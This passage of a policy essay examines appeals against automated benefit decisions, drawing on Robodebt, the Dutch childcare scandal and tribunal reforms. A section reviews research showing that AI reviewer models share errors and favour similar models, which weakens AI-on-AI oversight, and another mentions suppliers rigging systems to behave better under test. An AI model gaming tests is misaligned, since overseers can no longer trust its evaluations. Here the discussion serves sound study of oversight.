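Investigators also have good reason to keep some of their methods secret. Stewart would therefore let licensed representatives test fraud-detection systems on the affected person's behalf. Often this is unnecessary, because an agency can prove what someone owes without revealing why it chose to check her. The Dutch tax authority could have kept its risk indicators from a parent while showing her which payment was missing. But the same secrecy helped hide the use of citizenship as an indicator, so someone outside the agency needs to be able to inspect how it selects people.

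The time and work that proof requires are a more serious difficulty. The UK government warned that requiring prosecutors to prove that any computer device worked correctly could slow cases. Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules on computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function. This is somewhat reassuring, although he was comparing very different legal systems in a short speech. A deployer can also reduce the work by proving facts about the person instead of certifying the whole computer system. For example, if the tenant says she left her weekend job, the city can ask the employer.

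An agency that raises debts has to check each one properly before it sends the bill, since most people with a wrong debt never appeal. If a check cost A$400, checking would pay for itself if more than about 18 per cent of checks led to a debt of A$2,200, roughly the average Robodebt. But the correct debt was often much smaller, and then the check could cost more than it recovered. In that case the agency should not pursue the debt, because collecting it for less would mean making the recipient do the checking.

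No supplier can claim a trade secret in a fact such as a tenant's wages, so trade secrets matter only when a decision depends on the software's own judgement. A risk score is such a judgement, and there is no separate fact to check it against. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant could not find out how a program called COMPAS had weighed the information behind a risk score that influenced his sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised the problem but still allowed courts to use the program.

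Testing could have given Loomis evidence to argue with while the supplier kept its code secret. Stewart warns that a supplier might make its system behave better during tests, as in emissions-testing fraud, and proposes that regulators run unannounced tests. He would also require deployers to write these duties into their contracts with suppliers. Without such terms, a deployer may be unable to obtain the logs or run the old model when someone appeals. The deployer can negotiate for both before it buys the system, but the affected person has no say in the contract.

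## What makes a second look independent

Even when a deployer has to prove its case, it can win if the reviewer accepts whatever it says. If the tenant with the outdated payroll record asks for a review of the decision to refuse her, the value of that review depends on four properties. A reviewer can have some of these without the others.

| Property | What it means | How the tenant could lose without it |
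|---|---|---|
| Institutional independence | The reviewer's job does not depend on the body that made the decision | The reviewer's manager also has to keep rent support within budget |
| Power to change the result | The reviewer can replace the refusal with an approval | The reviewer agrees with her but can only ask the city to think again |
| Scope | The reviewer can examine the facts, the law and the fairness of the rule | The reviewer can correct her pay but cannot ask whether the city applies the right income test |
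| Freedom from the first decision-maker's errors | The reviewer does not rely on the same faulty evidence or assumptions | The reviewer looks her up in the same payroll file |

Institutional independence depends partly on how reviewers keep their jobs. Carney, who ruled against Robodebt in March 2017, sat on the Australian tribunal for a fixed term that ended later that year, and the government did not reappoint him. His rulings may not have been the reason, but a member who needs a minister's approval for another term may worry about ruling against the government, whatever the minister intends. Longer terms, or an independent panel that decides on reappointment, would reduce that worry.

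### How the Dutch court reasoned

Dutch judges did not depend on the tax authority and could overturn its decisions, yet their highest court upheld the "all or nothing" rule for eight years. A parent who disputed a demand first objected to the tax authority and then went to a district court. Either side could then appeal to the Council of State (Raad van State), which has one division that advises on draft laws and another that is the highest court for these disputes. The court's review of its own conduct, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021), counts 1,875 appeals about childcare allowance between 2008 and 2020. The court ruled in 1,591 of them, and about 1,000 concerned allowances that the authority had set to zero.

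An appendix to the 2020 report by the House of Representatives of the States General reconstructs the court's reasoning. The court held that a parent who could not prove she had paid all of her childcare costs had no right to any allowance for that year. The whole advance was therefore an overpayment, and section 26 of the benefits law made her liable to repay all of it.

Dutch administrative law has a general rule of proportionality, under which the harm a decision does must not be out of proportion to its purpose. But the rule applies only where other legislation leaves the agency a choice. The court held that the benefits law left none, so neither the tax authority nor a judge could consider how much the parent had paid or what repayment would do to her family. The court also rejected parents' claims under the European Convention on Human Rights, reasoning that an advance was not yet their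 property, so the authority took nothing from them by reclaiming it.

The court developed this reasoning in extreme cases. In one from August 2011, parents could account for only €1,600 of the €60,000 they had received. Before 2011, the court had issued only 22 rulings on childcare allowance. From late 2012, it applied the same reasoning to parents who could prove some of their costs, and later to parents who had left only part of their own contribution unproven.

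The district court in Rotterdam disagreed and applied the proportionality rule. It wrote to the Council of State to explain why, and judges from both levels discussed the letter at an informal meeting in February 2014. The Council's judges then debated it among themselves and kept to their position. They never answered the letter or addressed Rotterdam's arguments in their rulings. After another internal debate in 2016, they set out the strict reading in more detail.

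They did relax it slightly. In June 2016 they limited recovery to five years and accepted that rounding differences did not count. In April 2019 they stopped the authority from reclaiming a year's allowance from a parent who had not shown payment of €115.44 out of €11,891. But these exceptions did not help a parent who could not show payment of a few hundred euros.

On 23 October 2019 the court abandoned "all or nothing" in two rulings. It held that section 26 obliged parents to pay what the authority demanded but did not oblige the authority to demand everything, and that the Childcare Act allowed a partial allowance for someone who had paid part of the costs. Since the authority now had a choice, it had to apply the proportionality rule.

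One of these cases involved parents who had received €15,937 in each of two years. They could not account for €2,174 (about 14 per cent) in the first year and €8,016 (about 50 per cent) in the second. Under the old reading, they owed the full amount for both years.

### Whether the law left the judges a choice

The judges can be defended on the grounds that Parliament had written a strict law and seemed to want it strict. It had voted down proposals for a general hardship clause, and the judges took this into account. In the following years members of parliament repeatedly told ministers to be tougher, and the House rejected a request to investigate how harsh the demands were. Article 120 of the constitution also bars Dutch courts from reviewing whether Acts of Parliament are constitutional. The parliamentary committee nevertheless blamed the judges for going beyond what the law required.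 The court's president, van Ettekoven (2021), replied that it was decidedly unusual for such a committee to assess the legal work of the highest administrative court.

However, the law did not specify what should happen to a parent who could prove most of her costs, and the court now accepts that it had to choose an interpretation. In the earlier example, a parent received €10,000 and could prove all of her contribution except €500. Section 26 made her liable for the full amount the authority was to recover, which would have been €500 if the authority had set her allowance at €9,500. She owed €10,000 only because the court had already decided that any unproven amount reduced the allowance to zero.

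Legal scholars said little about this until it was too late to help most parents. The parliamentary appendix found only two authors who had criticised the case law before October 2019, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Afterwards, according to the Raad van State, most scholars who commented thought the old interpretation was wrong, while a minority defended it. The strict reading of section 26 had more supporters than the strict reading of the Childcare Act. Some also found the new interpretation strained, and the commentator Marseille wrote that it had required "some argumentative acrobatics".

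The court's treatment of other benefit disputes further weakens its defence. The Venice Commission points out that the same judges weighed proportionality under the same benefits law when people relied on the right to family life. In 2014 they asked whether ending one person's allowance was in reasonable proportion to the aim of doing so. They therefore had a way to consider the effect on a family, but ruled it out in childcare cases by deciding that the Convention's protection of property did not apply.

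Parliament could have solved the problem at any time by changing the law, and it added an explicit proportionality rule in 2020. But the judges could also have helped parents sooner, because in 2019 the court helped them without such a rule.

### What the judges did not see

More than sixty judges took part in the childcare allowance cases, so a few stubborn individuals cannot explain the delay. The court's review found no single cause. It concluded that the judges had trapped themselves with the interpretation they adopted in 2011 and 2012, and the court apologised to parents for failing to give them the legal protection they could expect. Some judges and lawyers at the court recalled that their colleagues' strong emphasis on treating all cases alike made it hard to raise doubts about an unjust result in a single case.

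The judges also depended on the tax authority to tell them what happened to parents who lost their cases. At hearings, its representatives routinely said that parents not accused of malice or gross negligence could have an affordable payment plan, and that the authority would stop collecting the rest after 24 monthly payments. The judges found this reassuring. They did not learn that the authority left some of a family's other debts out of its calculation, and could therefore demand more than the family was able to pay. Disputes about collection went to the civil courts, and the administrative judges seldom saw them.

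Settlements hid the problem too. From 2015 the court helped the two sides settle about a hundred cases, some with a more favourable decision for the parent. It kept no record of these settlements and did not tell the district courts about them. The settlements were good for the families concerned, but they produced no rulings that other parents could cite, and the court now thinks they delayed a change in the law for everybody else.

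The Venice Commission heard from several people that Dutch courts generally deferred to Parliament, and thought only a change in judicial culture could address this. It also saw shortcomings in how information reached the Council from the district courts, and suggested a separate forum where judges could share information. A forum might have helped with the wider consequences, but the Council had already received the letter from Rotterdam, so the judges needed to be willing to reconsider as well as better informed.

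In 2024 the second parliamentary inquiry recommended moving the court out of the Council of State, on the argument that an institution that advises on a law should not later judge disputes about it. The European Court of Human Rights had accepted the arrangement in an earlier case, and by 2021 only two members still sat in both divisions. A full separation would make the court look more independent, but it would probably not have saved these parents. The advisory division had warned that the benefits law needed a hardship clause, so any influence it had on the judges should have made them more lenient.

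Some of the changes the court proposed for itself address the causes it found more directly. It wants judges to check the government's information more critically and investigate the facts themselves when a citizen is at a disadvantage. It also wants them to decide case by case when a law is new, until they have seen enough different situations to settle on a general approach.

### When people review automated decisions

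An official who reviews an AI agent's decision may rely on its answer much as the Dutch judges relied on the tax authority's assurances. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms each, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

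In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three Dutch experiments comparing how far people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. They found no greater deference to the algorithm in studies of 605 and 904 people, or in a third study of 1,345 civil servants. People may still defer to any first answer, whoever or whatever produced it. Participants in the second study followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they were tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal.

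Reviewers can also disagree too readily. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better.

Reviewers do better when they have information that the system lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had heard the allegations and could look up the family's history.

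None of these studies involved an appeal, in which the affected person says the decision is wrong and may bring new evidence. The objection and any new evidence should make a reviewer less inclined to accept the first answer. The city could reduce that answer's influence further by hiding the agent's €2,150 until the reviewer has worked out the tenant's income from her payslips and her former employer's letter and written down a figure. This takes longer than approving a finished draft, but a reviewer who starts from the draft may add very little.

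### When the reviewer is another AI model

A second AI model may make the same mistakes as the first, although it could review every refusal within minutes and has no career to protect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

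*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. Models used as judges also gave higher marks to answers from models that resembled them. Buying the reviewing model from a different supplier is therefore sensible, but it does not guarantee an independent review.

The overlap in errors matters a great deal in an appeal. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. A second model reads the same files and also gets 100 wrong, so it is 90 per cent accurate. The table compares the case where the two models' errors are independent with the case where the second model repeats half of the first one's errors.

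| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals the second model corrects | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong refusals it repeats | 10 | 50 |
| Correct refusals it wrongly reverses | 90 | 50 |

The second model is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, but when it shares some of the agent's errors, it corrects only 50 of the 100 wrong refusals. A buyer who knew only its overall accuracy would expect it to correct 90. A person who was 80 per cent accurate, and whose errors were unrelated to the agent's, would correct 80. The person would also wrongly reverse 180 of the 900 correct refusals, so the city would have to decide how much it minded paying people who were not entitled to support.

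If the city replaced the agent's answers with the second model's, it would still have 100 errors in either case. It could do better by sending a person the files on which the models disagree. If the models shared half their errors, there would be 100 such files, and 50 of them would be wrong refusals. Reading those files would be a much better use of the person's time than reading all 1,000. But the other 50 wrong refusals would look especially likely to be correct, because both models had agreed on them. The city should therefore also send a person some of the files on which the models agree, and every file in which the tenant offers new evidence.

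Better models would make fewer reasoning mistakes, but they would still repeat the mistakes in the file. If the payroll record includes a job the tenant has left, two excellent models from different companies will both calculate €2,150. They will also both refuse someone who pays child maintenance if the city tells them to use income before maintenance is deducted. To give the second model a real chance of disagreeing, the city has to let it see the tenant's evidence, contact her former employer and read the law as well as the city's instructions.

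Even then, an AI reviewer might follow established case law too closely. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, varying whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, even when the model was told to decide more like a human judge. Sympathy had influenced the 31 American federal judges in an earlier version of the experiment. Newer models may behave differently, and most people would not want sympathy to decide every appeal. But in 2014 a reviewer that faithfully followed Dutch precedent would have upheld "all or nothing", while the Rotterdam judges did not.

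Some agencies have planned to combine an AI reviewer with a human one. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada planned to have a Google system read the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a decision to the human referee. The referee could reject the recommendation but would be tempted to accept it, as the radiologists were. If the agency also chose the model and wrote its instructions, it could narrow the review without changing the law or dismissing anyone. A tribunal that uses AI should therefore choose and instruct the system itself, and let the person appealing see the instructions and the recommendation in time to respond to them.

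## Why successful appeals did not stop the schemes

An independent reviewer can still change nothing beyond the case she is reviewing. Members of the Australian tribunal questioned income averaging in 431 decisions from 2016 onwards, yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019. The department had to follow each ruling only in that person's case. It could decide how to treat everyone else, and hardly anyone outside knew the rulings existed.

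### What the department did with the rulings

The old tribunal reviewed benefit decisions in two tiers. At the first, a member heard the recipient in private, normally with nobody from the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Whoever lost could appeal to the second tier, which considered the case afresh with both sides present and usually published its reasons. Kyrou, the tribunal's president in 2024, pointed out that the first-tier rulings therefore received no public scrutiny. They would have become public only if somebody had appealed against them.

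By January 2017 the department had paused the scheme after heavy criticism, and the ombudsman was investigating it. *Operation Myrtleford*, by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, reproduces the Royal Commission's findings about how officials responded to the investigation. At a meeting on 16 January, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not tell the ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice against averaging. The ombudsman later received that advice in a document that also contained new advice from 2017. The Royal Commission found that the 2017 advice was wrong and was influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. An explanation sent with the document falsely claimed that officials had changed the plan after the 2014 advice and so no longer needed new legislation. The original instructions to the lawyers would have shown that this was false, but officials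 deliberately withheld them.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors because a criminal court could not consider her key admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Carney was hearing his first Robodebt appeal during the same months. He used a power to demand the department's submissions on particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing, but it sent nobody. In its written submissions, the department skipped two of his questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He ruled in March 2017 that it was not. In April the ombudsman wrongly concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, and the department restarted it. The public could read the ombudsman's conclusion but not Carney's ruling.

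The department decided that it had no grounds to challenge Carney's ruling. It also did not disclose the ruling in later cases, although the government's rules on fair conduct in litigation required it to tell the tribunal. It never took any other first-tier defeat over averaging to the second tier. Its lawyers said this was because the rulings contained no error of law, but the department did not need to find an error to get a second hearing. And if Carney had made no legal error, the scheme was unlawful, so the lawyers' reason did not justify continuing it.

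A recommendation from May 2018 gives a more convincing motive. It advised against a challenge because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. The department defended itself by saying that some members accepted averaging, but it had helped to prolong the disagreement among members by not telling them about their colleagues' rulings.

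Elizabeth Bundy ran the department's internal reviews, so her staff could have applied Carney's reasoning to everyone who asked for one. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that she told the Royal Commission she had read neither his decision nor the 2014 advice. "I'd made the assumption these things had been resolved," she said. She also said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That would be about 33 decisions a year for each person, a lot of work on top of other duties but not impossible. In any case, the department's lawyers were already reviewing first-tier rulings, so the department needed only to pass the important ones on to the branch.

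The law obliges the department's secretary to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, but according to the Royal Commission, nobody told the secretary about the successful appeals. The Commission's report, as quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions or raising significant ones with senior officers.

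### Why it was cheap to lose

At an average of about A$2,200 a debt, giving up all 431 disputed debts would have cost the government less than A$1 million. It recovered about A$751 million through the scheme. Suppose officials cared only about money and were deciding whether to appeal against one of the rulings. Winning would save the government at most the A$1 million at stake in similar cases, while losing publicly could cost it the A$751 million, so an appeal would make sense only if they were more than 99.8 per cent sure of winning. On this reckoning, even officials who thought averaging was probably lawful would have done better to accept each loss quietly.

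The recipients could not force a higher tier to rule on the schemes. Those who won at the first tier had nothing to appeal against, and those who lost had a reason to continue but usually had no lawyer and could not read the rulings in which other people had won.

A company that uses an AI agent can do the same by refunding customers who complain and leaving the agent's instructions unchanged. Each refund looks like good service, and the customer doesn't know how many others are still paying.

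Justice Murphy, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, thought the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing so that a court could settle the law. Doing one or the other is a sensible minimum, but it does not guarantee a good result. The Dutch tax authority appealed when parents won, and the highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" rule for years. Dutch lawyers could at least read and criticise those judgments, although few did so in time.

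### What Australia changed

Parliament replaced the tribunal in October 2024 and gave the new one powers that address most of these failures. Parliament also strengthened the ombudsman's powers in 2025, according to Carney.

| What went wrong | What the law now provides | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody told the secretary about the pattern of rulings | The tribunal's president must report systemic issues to ministers and agencies, and summarise these efforts in an annual report | Nobody at the tribunal notices the pattern |
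| A ruling carried little weight in the next case | A Guidance and Appeals Panel, which includes the president or a deputy, can issue decisions that most other members must consider | The agency settles the case before the panel decides it |
| First-tier rulings stayed private | The tribunal must publish decisions that the president considers significant for law or policy | The president never hears of the decision |
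| The department stayed away from Carney's hearing | The tribunal can order an agency to take part | The member sees no need to ask |
| No standing body looked for faults across many cases | A revived Administrative Review Council can inquire into systemic issues | The council takes too long to report |
| An official misled the ombudsman | Public servants must actively assist the ombudsman, who has wider access to records | An official hides a document that the ombudsman does not know exists |

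The government stopped funding the decades-old council in the 2015–16 budget, which also included Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have called publicly for an end to the scheme once the adverse rulings began.

He also set out how the new tribunal might have responded to Carney's ruling. A senior member would have told the president in March 2017 that averaging appeared to be unlawful. The president would have asked staff to find the next such case and then sent it to the panel. The department would have had to attend, and the panel's published decision would have guided members in later cases. The department could have avoided a ruling by offering the recipient a good settlement, but the president could meanwhile have alerted ministers and asked the council to investigate.

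Kyrou says he "would like to think" that the tribunal would have acted by then. He headed the old tribunal at the time, so he was not a neutral judge of the reform, but his account is plausible. March 2017 would also have been a good time to stop the scheme, because it was still on hold. By late January the department had raised averaged debts against fewer than a fifth of the people it eventually pursued. But the panel might have been too slow. Cases from Services Australia took the old tribunal a median of 16 weeks in 2023–24. At that pace, a panel that received a case in late March would have ruled in July, after the scheme restarted, so the warning to ministers would have mattered more than the ruling.

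### What a quarterly report can reveal

The tribunal can publish a ruling and send it to a minister, but the agency still has to change what its staff or software do. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four agencies, which accounted for about 96 per cent of the tribunal's new cases, learned from rulings. Only two had an agency-wide plan for this, and neither had published it. The ombudsman observed that agencies sometimes left appeals to fairly junior lawyers and treated each ruling as relevant only to the person who had brought the case. In many cases the agency sent in documents but did not attend the hearing.

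The ombudsman's six broad principles call for a strategic vision, constructive engagement with the tribunal, action, appropriate support, the use of data and a focus on improvement. More specifically, the ombudsman recommends that every quarter an agency tell its senior executives and decision-makers how often the tribunal overturns its decisions, how many cases are settled or withdrawn, how long cases take and what the main themes are, and give them summaries of important cases. The agency should then set measurable goals and report on them to its head. The tax office, which the ombudsman does not oversee, has long had a formal programme for taking test cases to the tribunal and the courts.

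The report should include settlements and withdrawals, because otherwise an agency can hide a weak rule by giving in before each hearing. Executives would have learned almost nothing about Robodebt from the overturn rate alone. The tribunal made 545 decisions on averaging between 2016 and 2022, or about 20 a quarter, and ruled against the department in 79 per cent of them. If it made 3,250 decisions a quarter in all, one-fourth of Bundy's annual figure, and ruled against the department in 40 per cent of the other cases, the averaging cases would have raised the overall overturn rate only to 40.2 per cent.

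The themes would have revealed far more, but nobody had recorded which cases concerned averaging. According to Carney, the Royal Commission's staff had to identify those cases painstakingly because they were not labelled. A deployer of AI agents can avoid this problem by recording, with every decision, the version of the agent and the instructions and data it used. An executive could then see that the tribunal was overturning 79 per cent of the decisions that relied on one instruction.

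### The income apportionment dispute

A dispute over another method, income apportionment, tested how much had changed. When a job's pay period overlapped two benefit periods, Centrelink used to spread the pay across both. But the law required it to count income in the fortnight in which the person "first earned, derived or received" it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman dated the unlawful practice from about 2003, possibly earlier, until the law changed on 7 December 2020.

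In *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), the High Court of Australia describes how a small debt became the test case. Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014–15 while working irregular shifts at a grocery store. He mistakenly reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and in October 2019 the department billed him A$911.98. His payslips showed his weekly hours but not which days he worked. In the week of 4 to 10 August 2014 he earned A$473.55, and one benefit period ended on the Wednesday. Spreading his pay evenly over the week would put A$202.95 in the first period and A$270.60 in the second, even if he had worked only at the weekend.

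Chaplin won at the first tier, and this time the department appealed to the second. In August 2024 a panel led by Kyrou held that Chaplin earned each week's pay on the Sunday, when the working week ended. The department argued that if nobody could tell when he had earned the money, it should count in the fortnight when he received it. Chaplin argued that if nobody could tell, the money could not count at all. The panel's approach and the department's happened to produce the same debt of A$806.16.

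The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that in October 2024 the department announced it would review affected debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's. A public statement by the secretary, published by the Department of Social Services, describes a more cautious policy than the announcement's close similarity to Robodebt might suggest. Because Chaplin had appealed to the Federal Court, the department stopped most reviews and raised no new debts of this kind until the court ruled. It had already suspended collection in 2023. It would apply its own interpretation only for people with compelling reasons to want an answer sooner, and would warn them that the result might change.

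In July 2025 all three Federal Court judges rejected the panel's theory about Sundays. Lye (2025), by then the department's secretary, announced that the court had accepted his preferred interpretation. This overstated the department's success, because the two majority judges reached the department's result through a different provision. The third judge agreed with Chaplin.

On 17 June 2026, the High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal and preferred the department's reading. The judges could not accept that Parliament meant officials to ignore income they knew a person had received merely because they could not tell when the person had earned it. Lye (2026) welcomed the ruling, but it did not make apportionment lawful. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) maintains that the legislation never authorised it. The ruling would not make Robodebt's averaging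 lawful either, because an annual total does not show the fortnight in which a person received the money.

The department therefore turned out to be right to doubt the tribunal. If the law had forced it to adopt the panel's reading at once, it would have applied a legal error to every affected debt. An agency needs some freedom to disagree with a ruling. Under Robodebt, the department disagreed in secret and went on collecting. In 2024 it stated its position openly, kept collection suspended and put off deciding most cases until a court had ruled.

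This does not fully vindicate the new tribunal, because the old one decided Chaplin's case a few weeks before it closed. Kyrou had predicted that an agency would find it very difficult to ignore the new panel on a systemic issue, and would have to comply unless it appealed. In this dispute the recipient appealed to the courts. The tribunal had already ruled for the department on the debt, so the department had little reason to appeal. Chaplin had lawyers from Victoria Legal Aid, and getting a final answer took more than six and a half years from the first bill. Rudge and O’Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, note that his was the first social security case to reach the High Court in more than a decade. If he had not appealed, the department might have applied its own reading for years without a court confirming it.

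The pause also delayed appeals. People could not go to the tribunal until they had completed internal review, and the department suspended most of those reviews in July 2021. It restarted some in 2024, but otherwise people who wanted to clear their names or settle their debts had to wait. An agency that stops collecting debts should therefore keep hearing appeals, at least from people who ask.

### When too few people appeal

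Carney objects that the reforms still rely on people to appeal, since the tribunal cannot report a problem that never reaches it. He compares using individual appeals to fix systemic errors to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's pop gun. In his other 2026 article, on access to welfare justice, he is somewhat more hopeful, calling the reforms' potential to address systemic harm promising but untested.

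His objection fits Robodebt less well than one might expect, because the tribunal ruled against averaging hundreds of times and nobody acted on the rulings. The reforms address that failure, but they would do much less about an error that affects fewer people. Averaging led to about five adverse rulings for every 10,000 debts. At that rate, an error would have to affect more than 9,000 people before the tribunal could expect to see five cases. If a city's agent made the same mistake in 400 refusals, the tribunal would probably never see one of them.

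Income apportionment supports Carney's argument better. Up to three million people may have had debts calculated this way, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026), but appeals did not expose the error for at least sixteen years. The debts were small, with a median of A$330 according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*, and to notice the error a recipient would have had to know which benefit period each shift fell in.

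Group actions can overcome part of this difficulty. Few people would hire a lawyer over a debt of A$2,200, but hundreds of thousands of people can bring a case together, and an agency cannot end it by cancelling one person's debt. But Justice Murphy approved the first settlement of the Robodebt class action only in 2021, the year after the scheme ended, so the case did more to compensate people than to stop the harm. British subpostmasters won their group case about twenty years after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

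The claims in a group action also need something in common. The members of the Robodebt class action had a formula in common, but nearly a third of them still had weak claims. An AI agent that made 20,000 errors for 200 different reasons would leave lawyers with 200 groups of about 100 people, many too small to justify a lawsuit. A group action may also settle without a judgment on the law, which leaves the agency free to defend the same method later.

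A review that begins without a complaint can find errors that nobody has noticed. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment*, the agencies themselves reported apportionment to the ombudsman in February 2023, and two investigations followed. The agencies' report was not especially prompt, because the department had stopped raising and reviewing these debts 19 months earlier and must have suspected a problem by then. The ombudsman's 2017 investigation of Robodebt had a worse weakness, because it depended on officials who were willing to mislead the ombudsman.

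An outside auditor with direct access to the decisions would rely less on officials' explanations. The Royal Commission recommended giving some body the power to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed this recommendation as accepted but unfinished. Carney reports that the government's later consultation paper omitted enforcement, and that the job might at best go to a planned AI safety institute. An auditor could check random samples that include undisputed decisions, though it might still miss rare faults.

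### Correcting every similar case

Once an agency accepts that a rule is wrong, it has to decide what to do for people who never appealed. Robodebt was relatively easy to undo because the government needed to know only how it had calculated each debt, and did not need anyone's old payslips. It cancelled all demands based wholly or partly on averaging and repaid the money it had collected from them. This presumably also benefited some people who really had been overpaid.

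Michigan's agency reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed roughly nine times as many as appeals could have corrected. It could do this partly because the main question was whether it had enough evidence of fraud, which it could answer from its own files.

Recalculating apportioned debts would be much harder. Someone would have to find out which days people worked, and the government says the average affected debt is 19 years old. If a full check cost A$400, as in the earlier example, it would cost more than the median debt. The Australian Parliament passed the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* to deal with apportionment, and the government offered one-off payments instead of trying to reconstruct income for every fortnight. This is a reasonable response to lost evidence, but the agency could have avoided much of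 the problem by collecting the dates people worked while employers still had them. Carney notes that it had the power to demand them but chose not to use it routinely.

To correct similar cases, the city whose agent counted a tenant's old weekend job would have to look for other people with the same kind of outdated record. Suppose 400 of the year's 20,000 refusals rest on jobs that tenants have left. At a catch rate of 3.5 per cent, appeals would correct 14 of them. After the first successful appeal, the city searches for refused tenants whose files list an employer that has reported no recent pay. It finds 500, including 300 of the 400 who were wrongly refused. If contacting each tenant takes an hour, the city corrects 300 refusals in 500 hours without further appeals. The search still misses 100 wrong refusals, so the city should also write to the other refused tenants and ask whether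 their employment records are correct.

When the fault lies in the agent's instructions, the city can correct them and run all 20,000 refusals again. Suppose 1,000 of them now become approvals. Some might have changed on any rerun, so the city can also rerun the files with the old instructions to check. If 400 refusals become approvals even then, the correction accounts for only about 600 of the 1,000 changes. The other 400 or so point to a separate fault, since those tenants' rent support depended partly on chance. A person should check all 1,000 files, and the city should find out why the agent is so inconsistent before letting it refuse anyone else.

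## Collection during a dispute and compensation after it

If the department takes a student's tax refund to pay a Robodebt bill that she disputes, she goes without the money until she wins. If the department has to wait until the dispute is over, it bears the delay. Suspensive effect is the rule that an agency may not enforce a decision while it is disputed. This is the default in German administrative law, with exceptions that include taxes. Under Dutch law, a decision normally stays in force while someone objects to it.

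The rule protects people who face a debt or already receive a payment. It does not help the tenant whose claim for rent support the city refused, because suspending the refusal would not get her the money. She would need a provisional payment, which the city might never get back if she lost.

### Goldberg, Mathews and the cost of waiting

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare before giving them a hearing. Recipients could already send a written objection to a senior official, but they could not appear in person until the payments had stopped. The Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process required notice of the reasons, a chance to speak and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker, all before the payments ended. It reasoned that someone who loses her welfare may have nothing to live on while she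 waits, which also makes it harder to fight the decision. Justice Black objected that the state would have to keep paying people who were not entitled to welfare and could seldom repay it. He expected the state to respond by investigating people more thoroughly before granting them anything.

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) went the other way on disability benefits. George Eldridge could reply in writing before his payments stopped but could get a hearing only afterwards. The Court found this sufficient after weighing three factors:

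- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
- the public interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Supreme Court thought that disability benefits mattered less to survival than welfare, since people do not have to be poor to receive them, and that doctors' reports left less room for error than testimony. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to creditors. The parties also disagreed about the risk of error, citing reversal rates from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones.

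Due process binds American public bodies, not private companies, but any deployer can use the three factors. Suppose an AI agent decides that a tenant now earns too much to receive her rent support of €400 a month. If the payments stop, she may fall behind on her rent within weeks. An official can check her payslip in ten minutes, and continuing to pay her for a month costs the city €400 if the agent was right. The city should keep paying until an official has checked.

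Suppose a shop's agent denies a customer an €80 refund for a broken kettle. The shop can reasonably refuse first and review later, because most customers can wait for €80 and a shop that paid every claim first would seldom recover the money from dishonest customers. But the shop already has the customer's money, so the review needs a deadline to stop the shop from letting it drag on. Refusing first is harder to justify for larger amounts, such as a €2,000 tax refund that someone may need for next month's rent.

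### Collecting Robodebts

Robodebt was most aggressive when the department used private debt collectors and garnished tax refunds, taking the money before it reached the person. An agency that has to ask for payment can learn from a refusal that the person may dispute the debt. Garnishing removes that signal, and the person has to start a dispute to get her own money back.

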